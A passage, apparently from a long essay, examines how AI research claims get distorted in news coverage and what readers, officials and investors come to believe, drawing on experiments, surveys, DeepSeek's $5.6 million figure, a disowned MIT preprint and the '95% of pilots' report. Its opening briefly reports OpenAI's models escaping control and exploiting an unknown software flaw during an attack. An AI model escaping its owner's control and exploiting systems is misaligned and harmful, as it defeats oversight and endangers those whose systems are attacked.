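Two months before the essay appeared, Casey Newton answered a cruder version of the security argument in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. People on Bluesky had called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. Newton found this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up dealing with the police. He accepted that a company might try to present a security failure as proof that its product is powerful, but doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

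He also answered the objection that human-like language can excuse the people who built a model by attributing intentions to the model. He agrees that it can, but he thinks a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, and that the attack showed both the company's responsibility and its lack of full control.

Newton and the essay agree more than their headlines suggest. Both hold OpenAI responsible, and Newton stresses that it left its models unattended. They differ over what else the attack showed. Bad security doesn't rule out a capable attacker. OpenAI says its models found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw during the attack. If so, weak safeguards explain why the models had the opportunity but not how they were able to use it.

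In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport recommends discounting company claims almost entirely until outsiders can check them. The Erdős episode shows why this rule is appealing, because OpenAI staff had presented a literature search as new solutions. But the rule only justifies treating a claim as unchecked, and people can easily go further and conclude that it is false. Readers who did so with the encryption discoveries were proved wrong within a week.

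### The record since September

Sceptics' claims about AI have held up worst in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always have smooth solutions. AkitaOnRails' *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads from OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post from 9 September, treats OpenAI's announcement that it had solved a Millennium problem as propaganda and describes the problem as "brute-forced". That is at most a complaint about the method, because the amount of computing used to find a proof does not affect whether the proof is correct.

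In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI. The hypothesis, another of the seven problems, is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and it was perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics. Three years earlier, newspapers had reported that ChatGPT could no longer recognise a prime.

The November proof doesn't settle whether the summer results that Gebru and Bender discussed were new. But they also asked in their essay whether the public was seeing a series of real breakthroughs or just marketing. In mathematics, the breakthroughs are now clearly real, and anyone who still relied on the essay's verdict in December would badly underestimate what AI can do there. The companies' results were also marketing, but that doesn't make them false.

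The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December make it harder to dismiss the companies' security claims wholesale, but they don't show that Anthropic's comparison of Mythos with human experts is accurate. That needs a separate test. The case for holding companies to account is at least as strong as before, because a more capable model can do more damage when its owner leaves it unattended.

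Nobody has measured whether coverage as a whole makes AI look stronger or weaker than it is. Researchers would need a representative sample of claims from the news and a fair test of each. They would also have to decide whether to compare a claim with what the model could do when the story appeared or with what the best models could do, say, a year later, because the same claim can exaggerate the first and understate the second.

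## What readers come to believe

A distorted story might mislead readers about the study it covers or change their view of AI in general, and either effect might last a day or several years. There is good experimental evidence for the first effect, though most of it comes from health news. The evidence for the second is much thinner, and hardly anyone has checked how long either effect lasts.

### Health stories with and without spin

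Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, collected 30 real news stories about drugs, all with spin in the headline and the text, and rewrote each one without it. They recruited 900 members of Inspire, an American online community for patients and carers, for a survey about medical news. Each participant read one version of one story and rated how likely the drug was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The researchers ran a separate trial, with 300 people and ten stories, for each of three kinds of research.

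| Research in the story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or cells | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials in people, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These effects are large, roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. Answers to other questions, such as whether doctors should offer the drug soon, were consistent with them.

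The size of the effect partly reflects how the researchers chose and rewrote the stories. They looked for studies that had attracted a lot of attention, and if several stories about a study had spin, they took the one with the most. Ordinary coverage would probably mislead readers less. When rewriting the stories, the researchers toned down the language and also added a warning to each one. In their standard warning for animal and laboratory research, they wrote that fewer than 1% of drugs studied at that stage are approved for patients. Lower ratings could therefore come from removing the spin, adding the warning, or both.

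Removing the spin from stories about animal and cell studies made readers less optimistic, but they still gave an average rating of 5.8, above the middle of the scale. Although that rating isn't a probability, it is generous for drugs that so rarely reach patients.

The participants were also unusual. The team sent 80,763 invitations to get 900 answers, more than 80% of the participants were women, and most were over 50. Random assignment makes the comparison of the two versions fair, but another group of readers might react more or less strongly. The effect was smaller in the earlier trial, in which some of the same researchers had specialists read cancer abstracts. Boutron and colleagues suggest that specialists are better at interpreting research, and that abstracts contain less spin and more detail than news stories do.

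A reader of the Model M story would probably be misled in the same direction, but the effect might be weaker because most readers of a story about a chatbot have used one and already have an opinion of it. The participants in the drug trials knew nothing about the treatment beyond what they read in the story, and the researchers had even replaced its name with an invented one.

### How readers understand causal words

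In the 2011 press releases, changing "is associated with" to "might cause" counted as exaggeration, because the second phrase makes a stronger claim. Readers may not notice the change. Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how strongly one thing caused another. The participants separated three groups of phrases:

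- Direct statements, such as "makes" and "increases", which they read as the most causal.
- Statements with "can", such as "can make" and "can increase".
- Weaker statements, such as "might cause", "linked" and "associated with".

Readers didn't consistently distinguish between phrases such as "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with", although "might cause" raises the possibility of a cause and "associated with" does not. An editor who changes "linked to" to "might cause" therefore probably misleads readers less than one who changes "might" to "can".

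Adams and colleagues reanalyzed the causal claims that Sumner and colleagues had collected, ignoring changes that readers don't reliably notice. Fewer of the claims then counted as exaggerated, though the link between press releases and news remained. In the later trial that altered press releases, Adams and colleagues also followed readers' distinctions, sorting headlines only into strong and cautious.

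Readers may infer causation even from the most careful wording. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) found that the phrasing affected which causal direction people inferred. People took "X is associated with Y" to mean that Y causes X, but took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y.

Suppose a survey finds that people who use chatbots a lot are lonelier. If the same pattern holds for this subject, the headline "Chatbot use associated with loneliness" would lead readers to think that lonely people turn to chatbots, while "Chatbot use associated with increased risk of loneliness" would lead them to think that chatbots make people lonely. Both headlines are correct, but neither supports either conclusion. An explanation can have a similar effect, as the title of *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal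 belief about smoking and cancer* indicates. If a story also speculated that chatbots replace time with friends, it would make the claim that chatbots cause loneliness more convincing without adding evidence.

Cautious wording still helps, since readers take "associated with" as a weaker claim than "increases". But a plain statement that the study can't show cause leaves less to interpretation.

### How readers understand general statements

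Peters and Chin-Yee found that chatbots' summaries often contain generics, which are unquantified statements about a whole category. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) then compared how different audiences interpret generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged them more generalisable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still.

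Readers can therefore misunderstand a claim even when nobody has exaggerated. A cardiologist who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may mean that they did so on average in the trials, and expect colleagues to know the limits. A layperson who doesn't know them may read the sentence as a rule for nearly everyone. Adding the word "some" can prevent this, as in a headline Clelland and Haigh give, "Exercise helps some teens quit smoking." They also cite earlier research in which generic language made the claims in journal articles seem more important and more generalisable.

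Some results do apply to nearly everyone, so scientists aren't necessarily right about how to interpret a generic statement. The problem is that readers may interpret it differently without the writer noticing. Chatbots could make this worse at two points, first by treating a generic statement in a paper as broader than its authors meant, and then by passing on another generic statement to a reader who also takes it broadly.

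The class-level claims that Gringras and Salahshoor counted are often generics. If laypeople interpret these as they interpret the statement about statins, they will apply both "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning" and "LLMs outperform lawyers" to more models than the researchers would. This can add to understatement or inflation, depending on the claim.

### Experiments with news about AI

Misleading someone about a study is easier to demonstrate than changing their view of AI. In *The hype effect*, researchers showed 622 people in the United States one of ten news videos, chosen at random. The videos varied in four ways:

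- The topic was self-driving cars or finance.
- The amount of hype was none, low or high.
- The outcome was positive or negative.
- The source was neutral, an international broadcaster or a scientific institution.

Afterwards, the participants reported their emotions, evaluated the message, and rated the credibility of scientists, journalists and the source. Neither the amount of hype nor the tone had much direct effect on how credible participants found scientists. Their ratings of journalists and the source depended more on their existing attitudes to AI, their emotions and who made the video.

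The main outcomes measured whom viewers trusted, not what they thought AI could do. Hype could convince a viewer that driverless cars will arrive next year without changing how much they trust scientists. People retelling the result could easily overlook this distinction and report that "hype doesn't affect the public".

The design also limits what the trust results can show. The four features allow up to 36 combinations, more than ten videos can include, which makes the effect of hype harder to separate from that of the topic or the source. If the groups were about equal, each video had around 62 viewers. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least half a standard deviation. Pooling several videos would make smaller effects detectable, but a modest one could still have been missed.

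Anxious viewers rated everyone as less credible. The study's abstract describes anxiety as a link between the message and trust. However, the researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the viewers' anxiety, so people who were already nervous about AI may simply have distrusted those who talk about it.

Researchers can measure views of AI directly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of material like that found online, and then answered again. The packets described an AI system in either human or plain terms. The same method could test the effects of inflated coverage, with packets that either included or omitted the model version, the test conditions and the comparison group. The follow-up questions could ask what today's best models can do and how soon they will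 do more.

A single text may not be enough to change such views. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated their agreement with statements before and after a short reading. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) None of the readings changed their stated beliefs significantly. The participants are a poor stand-in for the public because they all had either a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work. They also read arguments, not distorted news. But most adults have now seen hundreds of stories about AI and used it themselves, so one more story should have less effect on their view of AI than on their view of a drug they had never heard of.

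### What people know about AI

Surveys can't isolate the effect of a story, but they can show how much knowledge readers have to check it against. A project led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% thought they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents scored 48% on average. Random guessing would average 50% if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only possible answers.

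Daily users were much more confident, with 82% saying they understood the basics, but they scored only 49%. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, said that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". That may be true, but people who feel confident about technology are also more likely to start using AI, and comparing users with non-users can't separate the two explanations. The participants came from a non-random online panel, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between confidence and knowledge.

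In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans and 41% of daily AI users knew what "LLM" stands for. A headline that begins "LLMs fail" can mean little to most of its readers until someone translates it into "AI fails", which makes the claim even broader.

For the Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), Harvard researchers surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and tested their familiarity with AI executives by including invented people in a list. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI* that 53% of men and 40% of women claimed to know of the fictitious Susan Milner and Craig Dalton. Men and women gave wrong answers about AI itself at roughly the same rate, according to Yildirim's *Men Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026).

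Landymore's Futurism article describes the 53% as men who "pretend to know". Some probably were pretending, but others may have mistaken two ordinary names for those of people they had read about. The survey recorded only their answers, so it can't be used to distinguish the two groups. The headline also leaves out the women, two in five of whom made the same claim.

### What people expect from AI

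Most Americans are wary of AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited participants at random and found more negative than positive views in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, when Pew used slightly different wording, the ratio of concerned to excited was about two to one.

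A majority also thinks AI is moving too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% held this view and 8% thought AI was moving too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

None of these figures measures whether people overestimate AI. Someone who wants AI to slow down because they think it will soon outperform every doctor would count as concerned, and so would someone who thinks it is unreliable and resents companies for forcing it on them. Roser reports a September poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and concludes that most believe there is such a risk. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the poll question, which was about how concerned people were, not how likely they thought the threat was.

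Forecasts are better evidence of what people believe AI can do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), AI experts predicted much faster progress than the general public did, but significantly slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. The public group had about 1,400 members, many of them especially engaged participants from earlier research, so less engaged people might give different answers.

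If the experts were right, the public was underestimating how fast AI would improve, even while worrying about it. That doesn't fit the simple idea that years of hype have made people expect too much. It doesn't rule out inflation, though, because someone can overestimate what a chatbot can do today and underestimate what its successors will do in five years. The comparison is also more than a year old, and much has changed since.

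### Why a survey cannot show that coverage caused a belief

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again surveyed experts, the public and people with a record of accurate forecasts, repeating a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The repeated question can show that views have changed but not why, because over that year people read news about AI, used it at work, talked to friends and perhaps lost a job.

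Comparing people who read a lot of AI news with people who don't is also an unreliable way to measure how the news affects their beliefs. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people have jobs that AI might replace, and that 80% of them follow AI news, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that 70% of the people with jobs at risk worry about AI, compared with 30% of the others, whether or not they read the news. Then 62% of the people who follow AI news would be worried, compared with 38% of those who don't, even though reading it had no effect.

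| | Follow AI news | Don't follow AI news |
|---|---|---|
| Job at risk | 280 of 400 worried | 70 of 100 worried |
| Job not at risk | 30 of 100 worried | 120 of 400 worried |
| Everyone | 310 of 500 worried (62%) | 190 of 500 worried (38%) |

A survey would find that news readers were 24 percentage points more likely to worry, even though the news had no effect. Researchers could correct for this by comparing people with similar jobs, but they can only correct for differences they have thought of and measured. Worry can also increase news reading, because worried people may look for alarming stories and recommendation feeds will then supply more of them.

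What people have read is also difficult to measure, because surveys usually rely on memory, and around half of the Harvard participants remembered executives who don't exist.

Journalists still claim that learning about AI turns people against it. The headline of Wilkins (2026) is *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, but the summary attached to the article describes growing familiarity only as "coinciding with" a rise in negative views. The people becoming more familiar with AI may not be the ones whose views are becoming more negative. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults, so daily use was associated with little difference in worry.

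Readers' beliefs sometimes match the coverage so closely that it seems likely to have influenced them. The Shorenstein Center's researchers also analysed more than 78,000 American news articles about AI and found that they cited men as experts 4.3 times as often as women. Few of the people they surveyed said they often saw women as expert voices in AI news. This match is unsurprising because the participants were describing the coverage itself, whereas a belief about what AI can do has many more possible sources.

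### Corrections and lasting effects

The drug trials measured readers' beliefs in the same online session as the reading, and people watched the videos about AI just before answering the questions. Any change in belief could have lasted for months or faded within hours.

Two cases from medicine hint that news can have longer effects. Boutron and colleagues recount how patients with the nerve disease ALS quickly began taking lithium after animal research and an early human study, before later trials found that it didn't help. They also cite an analysis of British medical records in which more people stopped taking statins after widely reported controversial articles about the drugs. The analysis can't prove that the articles were responsible, and other researchers have questioned its interpretation. Still, both cases suggest that people can act on a report before anyone corrects it.

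Psychologists have known for decades that people often keep relying on information after learning it was wrong, a tendency they call the continued influence effect. Many of their experiments use invented events, such as a warehouse fire, so they are only a rough guide to how readers respond to corrections of AI news.

A correction also has to reach the people who saw the original. Suppose 100,000 people read a story that raises their estimate of an AI tool by two points too many on a ten-point scale, and 5,000 of them later see the correction. Even if it fully corrects those 5,000 estimates, the average across all 100,000 readers will still be 1.9 points too high. The Washington Post's note about the robot hand and the Rubik's cube helps anyone who opens the article now, but people who read it when it was published had little reason to go back.

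Repeated overstatement might eventually make people distrust AI researchers, but the evidence for this is weak. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* surveyed a panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025 about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists got the worst ratings overall because respondents believed AI science was causing unintended consequences. If broken promises were the main complaint, one would expect lower credibility ratings to explain the gap instead.

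Distrust of a news site can also lead readers to underestimate a real advance. In the example of the reposts, one report with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised a reader's estimate from 10% to 18%. If the reader has seen the site exaggerate often enough to lower that ratio to 1.2, the same report raises the estimate only to about 12%. Discounting a poor source is sensible, but the reader discounts its accurate stories equally. To test whether people react this way, researchers would have to show the same readers several overstated stories over a period of weeks, tell them how each claim turned out, and then give them a true one.

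## What policymakers and markets come to believe

The experiments on readers measure only opinions, but officials and investors also act on theirs, and they too usually rely on somebody else's summary of the research. Officials who cited a doubtful claim, or share prices that fell after one, are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the claim caused the decision or the fall, because either might have happened without it.

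### How research reaches officials

A member of the US Congress who wants to know whether AI will put people in her state out of work can look into the question without reading a research paper. Her staff might give her a short briefing from the Congressional Research Service, which summarises research for Congress without taking sides. She might also question witnesses at a hearing, skim a think tank's report, read a news story or meet a lobbyist from an AI company.

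Hearings depend on a small number of people. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six Senate Judiciary Committee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. It looks for shared ideas about AI, including those that reflect the industry's view of the public interest. These ideas are hard to check against research because a witness can describe what "AI" will do without naming a model or paper.

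Officials may also see different research depending on their politics. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites a study of congressional committees and think tanks that was not limited to AI. It found that only 5% of the papers cited by either party's side were cited by both. Lobbyists mostly meet officials in private, so outsiders can't easily tell what research they present or how accurately they describe it.

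### What people cite when they write to regulators

Public comments are easier to study. When an American agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* covers 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Preprints made up 41.9% of the research citations. The paper also counted citations to laws, government documents and websites. Websites, a category that includes news stories and social media posts, were the most common kind of source.

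In comments of the same length sent to regulators, universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and businesses cited far more websites than research. This doesn't refute the argument that hype serves industry power, because companies can also use lobbying, testimony and the press to influence policy.

When businesses did cite research, 117 of their 748 citations were to their own organisation's work, and 75 of those were to preprints. A regulator may therefore receive a company's own unreviewed paper as evidence about technology the company sells. The researchers present this pattern as something to study further, not a firm result.

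An agency's citation of a public comment in a final rule doesn't prove that the comment influenced the rule. A study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court.

Even research on this subject can distort a claim. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* compares its own figure of 41.9% with a finding, credited to "Suh and Byrne", that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The apparent source is *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, for which Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched an index of academic publications, not policy documents, for the words "AI" and "policy". They then counted how many of the papers cited at least one arXiv preprint. Among American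 papers, the share rose from 3% in 2015 to 50% in 2023, then fell to 38% in 2024.

Suh and colleagues state that they did not focus on official policy documents. Their percentages also aren't comparable with the 41.9%, which is a share of all the research citations in the comments. Theirs are shares of papers, and a paper counts even if only one of its 80 references is a preprint.

Researchers could study official documents directly with Overton, a searchable index launched in 2019 that records what policy documents cite. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) points out that these citations may reveal only what the documents' authors noticed, not what policymakers did. The index also can't record news stories that officials read but didn't cite. None of these studies counts how often official documents on AI rely on news coverage, so the evidence has to come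 from individual cases.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about $590 billion in market value, a one-day record. Many stories about the fall said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built a model as good as the best American ones for about $5.6 million.

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, released in December 2024. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the total hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

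| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustments, such as matching people's preferences | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total number of chip-hours is plausible, since the 2,048 chips DeepSeek describes would reach it in 57 days of running day and night. The rental price is only an assumption, and at $3 per chip-hour the total cost would be $8.4 million.

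The researchers also noted that the figure covers the official training of V3 and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments", in which a team removes or changes one part of a system to see what difference it makes. It was not an estimate of the total DeepSeek spent creating the model. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, in the R1 series, and the table has no line for training that model.

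DeepSeek did not publish the excluded costs, but *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open American model, gives an idea of how experiments add up. Choosing one setting for one stage of fine-tuning involved trying four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's final adjustments, though still small beside the main training. *Olmo 3* reports how long the work took instead of giving a single dollar figure.

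### How the cost changed in the retelling

PC Gamer's *Nvidia share price plummets as it loses more than $600B in valuation* applied the $5.6 million figure to R1, a newer reasoning model that DeepSeek had released the week before. It also quoted DeepSeek's explanation for the low cost, which comes from the start of the paragraph that ends with the caveat. *Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Causes Record $588B Nvidia Loss* (2025), on a software vendor's website, went further and described R1 as "costing just $5.6 million to develop", although the figure leaves out the research and experiments that are part of development. The page then compared this amount with the "hundreds of millions or billions" that American companies spend.

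California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* was more careful, naming V3 and the H800 chips and describing the sum as the cost of training.

Comparing one training run with another is fairer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Meta used better chips, but even at $2 an hour its run would have cost about $62 million. DeepSeek's saving was therefore large, at roughly eleven to one, but much smaller than comparing $5.6 million with billions suggests. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* gave the ratio as 11, but called it a difference in "hardware cost".

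In an example from *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an AI fact-checker wrongly called the $5.6 million figure for V3's cost a "community-derived estimate" that the V3 paper did not report. The paper reports it in both a table and the text. The sentence being checked also gave the chip-hours as 2,788 million instead of 2.788 million. The fact-checker caught that error and rejected the sentence, so *DeepResearchEval* counts the verdict as correct.

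### Did the figure cause Nvidia's fall?

Nvidia's shares closed nearly 17% lower that Monday. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee of Reuters reported that investors feared a low-cost Chinese model would threaten the leading AI companies, and that DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

The cost estimate had been public for a month, so it can't explain the date on its own. R1's release, the app's popularity and the wave of news coverage were all more recent. Much of this news built up over a weekend, when American stock markets were closed, so even minute-by-minute share prices would not separate the effects of individual stories.

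Many investors would probably have sold even if every story had included the caveat, because they would still have learned that a company without Nvidia's best chips had trained a competitive model with a fraction of the usual computing. Some may have sold more because they thought $5.6 million covered everything, but nobody has measured how many. Even an investor with the correct figure would have had to guess whether cheaper training would lead AI companies to buy fewer chips or to train more models.

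President Trump said the same day that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, and that a less expensive method was good news. He had evidently heard about the cost, but his remarks were too general to show which figure he had seen or whether anyone had told him what it excluded.

The cost also came up in arguments about American limits on chip exports to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats V3 as evidence that such limits can't completely stop Chinese companies from building models close to the frontier. The study also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as complaining that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chip-hours matter more than dollars for this argument, but the chip-hour count is also incomplete, because the experiments excluded from the cost would have needed chips too.

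### A preprint that MIT disowned

In DeepSeek's case, the original was clearer than many of the retellings. Officials accurately repeated the claims of a preprint on AI and scientific discovery, but the preprint itself turned out to be unreliable.

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released a study of an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. The tool suggested new materials for them to test. According to The Decoder, the study reported that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations.

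The Wall Street Journal covered the study within days, and The Atlantic and Nature also covered it. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* describes the Journal's favourable headline, which was about whether AI would help or harm workers, with the promise of a surprising answer from a 26-year-old. Two prominent MIT economists praised the work. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, said "It's fantastic," and David Autor said he was "floored". Neither was fully independent, since the paper's acknowledgements, in a footnote, included both.

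| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Toner-Rodgers releases the preprint |
| Early February 2025 | MIT conducts a confidential review after concerns about the data |
| 27 March 2025 | The Congressional Research Service summarises the preprint for Congress |
| 1 April 2025 | Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cites it in a speech |
| 16 May 2025 | MIT disowns it, and the Congressional Research Service issues a corrected briefing |
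| July 2026 | The speech is still online with the citation and no correction |

The preprint was one of three studies in the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025). The briefing stated as fact that scientists with the tool "discovered 44% more new materials" than colleagues without it. It linked to the paper but did not mention that it had not been peer reviewed.

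Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, cited the preprint in a footnote to support the finding that AI helps the strongest performers most in complex work such as scientific research. She did not use the 44% figure.

Both citations came weeks after MIT's review, but the review was confidential, so neither institution could have learned of it from a public source. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT announced that it had "no confidence" in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was influencing discussions and projections even though no journal had published it.

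MIT cited student privacy law and its own policy as reasons for not disclosing the outcome of its review, so its statement doesn't reveal what was wrong with the data. The study can't be used as evidence that AI helps materials scientists or that it fails to help them.

News outlets also had to correct their coverage. The Atlantic added a note to a podcast episode about the study, explaining that arXiv had removed the paper over the validity of the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements. Toner-Rodgers had not responded to the magazine's request for comment.

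Labelling the study as a preprint would have been more accurate, but it might not have deterred officials. In her passage on who gains from AI, Lagarde cited four studies, all as working papers, which economists routinely use before a journal has reviewed them. Her audience could not have told from the label which of the four to doubt.

### What the preprint changed

The preprint probably made little difference to Lagarde's speech. She cited two other studies, one about running a business and one about investing, for her claim that AI may favour strong performers. Without the preprint, she could have kept the claim and dropped only the words "like scientific research". Her main recommendations, on investment, regulation, energy and skills, did not depend on the preprint.

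The first version of a Congressional Research Service briefing reported that AI tools helped less experienced workers most in two studies, but that a preprint found larger gains for scientists who were already productive. The Service removed the preprint on the day of MIT's statement and added a note quoting the statement. The revised briefing, based on the two remaining studies, reports that AI helped less experienced workers more. Someone who read only the first version would have come away with a different idea of who benefits.

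This is only an effect on a briefing, and nothing in either version connects the preprint to a vote or a law. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the speech and the briefing as official references to the paper, but neither was a policy decision.

### The 95% report

NANDA, a project at MIT's Media Lab, released *The GenAI Divide* in August 2025. News stories soon reported that 95% of company AI pilots fail.

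According to Virtualization Review (2025), the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, held 52 structured interviews with people from various organisations, and gathered 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences between January and June 2025. Fortune (2025), in one of the first stories about the report, reported 150 interviews and 350 employees surveyed. Readers of that story would have thought the researchers had more than twice as many interviews and survey responses as they did.

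It is less clear what counted as success. NANDA counted a specialised AI tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity, profit or both. By that definition, a tool could succeed without affecting profit and loss. Yet the report's summary says most pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss, and that 95% of organisations get no return at all.

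The "95% of pilots" version also doesn't match NANDA's chart for specialised tools, in which 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The chart's figure for successful use of general-purpose chatbots was 40% of organisations, so a company could have failed with a specialised tool while its staff used ChatGPT productively every day.

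The sample was also small and not random. If the 5% came from the interviews alone, it would represent two or three of 52 organisations. Even if those 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for three out of 52 would run from about 1% to 16%. Companies whose staff attend conferences and agree to discuss AI may have had better or worse results with it than other companies.

NANDA also had a possible stake in the result. It develops ways for AI agents to work together, and the report attributed failed projects partly to tools that didn't learn or adapt. A second Fortune article (2025) pointed out that NANDA might benefit if companies concluded they needed more agents, but found no sign that it had skewed the results.

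### Did the report move markets or officials?

According to the headline of that second article, the report had "spooked investors". American technology shares fell on 19 August, the day after Fortune's first story, so the timing fits. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and investors were waiting for a speech by the Federal Reserve chairman that Friday. Technology shares had also risen a long way, which gave investors a reason to sell on any bad news.

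The report may have prompted some investors to sell technology shares, and it certainly gave journalists an explanation for the sales. The general fall in technology shares can't show whether the report caused any of them. To find out, researchers could examine share prices in the minutes after the story spread. They could also compare companies that depend heavily on selling AI to businesses with those that don't.

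The figure's influence on officials is even less clear. In an article about a Bank of England warning that the AI boom could end badly, London Loves Tech cited MIT research, not the Bank, for the claim that "95 per cent of organisations" get no return. The article shows only that a journalist connected the figure to the warning, though a hurried reader might assume that the Bank had relied on it.

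Central banks have their own data on share prices and borrowing, so they can worry about an overheated market without a survey of AI pilots. Even if its staff had read the report, the Bank's warning would not confirm that 95% of projects fail, just as the German agency's review of the encryption rumour did not make the rumour more likely to be true.

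## Which remedies have been tested

Officials and investors can't easily restore what a summary has left out, so many remedies are meant for the people who write the papers, press releases and stories. Researchers have tested some of these remedies in experiments, mostly with health news. Most of those designed for AI research are still proposals.

### A checklist for authors

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, of 13 items that anyone who tests a language model should report. Medical journals already have checklists for AI trials and prediction models, but these don't cover the most common kind of study, in which researchers try an existing model on a task.

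*LLMs as Science Journalists* (Alshomary, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained to interview researchers, who could use the interviews to practise explaining their work to the public. According to the abstract, the trained models asked more relevant questions about the research's impact on society, and most people in a user study preferred the trained interviewer to "general-purpose LLMs".

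| VERSIO-AI item | What the abstract contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | Nothing |
| 2. Provider and means of access | Nothing |
| 3. Dates of the tests | Nothing |
| 4. Which model in the family, and why | Nothing |
| 5. Whether the claim concerns the best models, those in everyday use or one tier | "General-purpose LLMs", which could mean any of these |
| 6. Comparison, with versions | "General-purpose LLMs", without versions |
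| 7. Reasoning on or off | Nothing |
| 8. Amount of reasoning | Nothing |
| 9. Tools and web search | Nothing |
| 10. Scaffolding and number of turns | Conversations, but not their length |
| 11. Prompts | Nothing |
| 12. Sampling settings and number of runs | Nothing |
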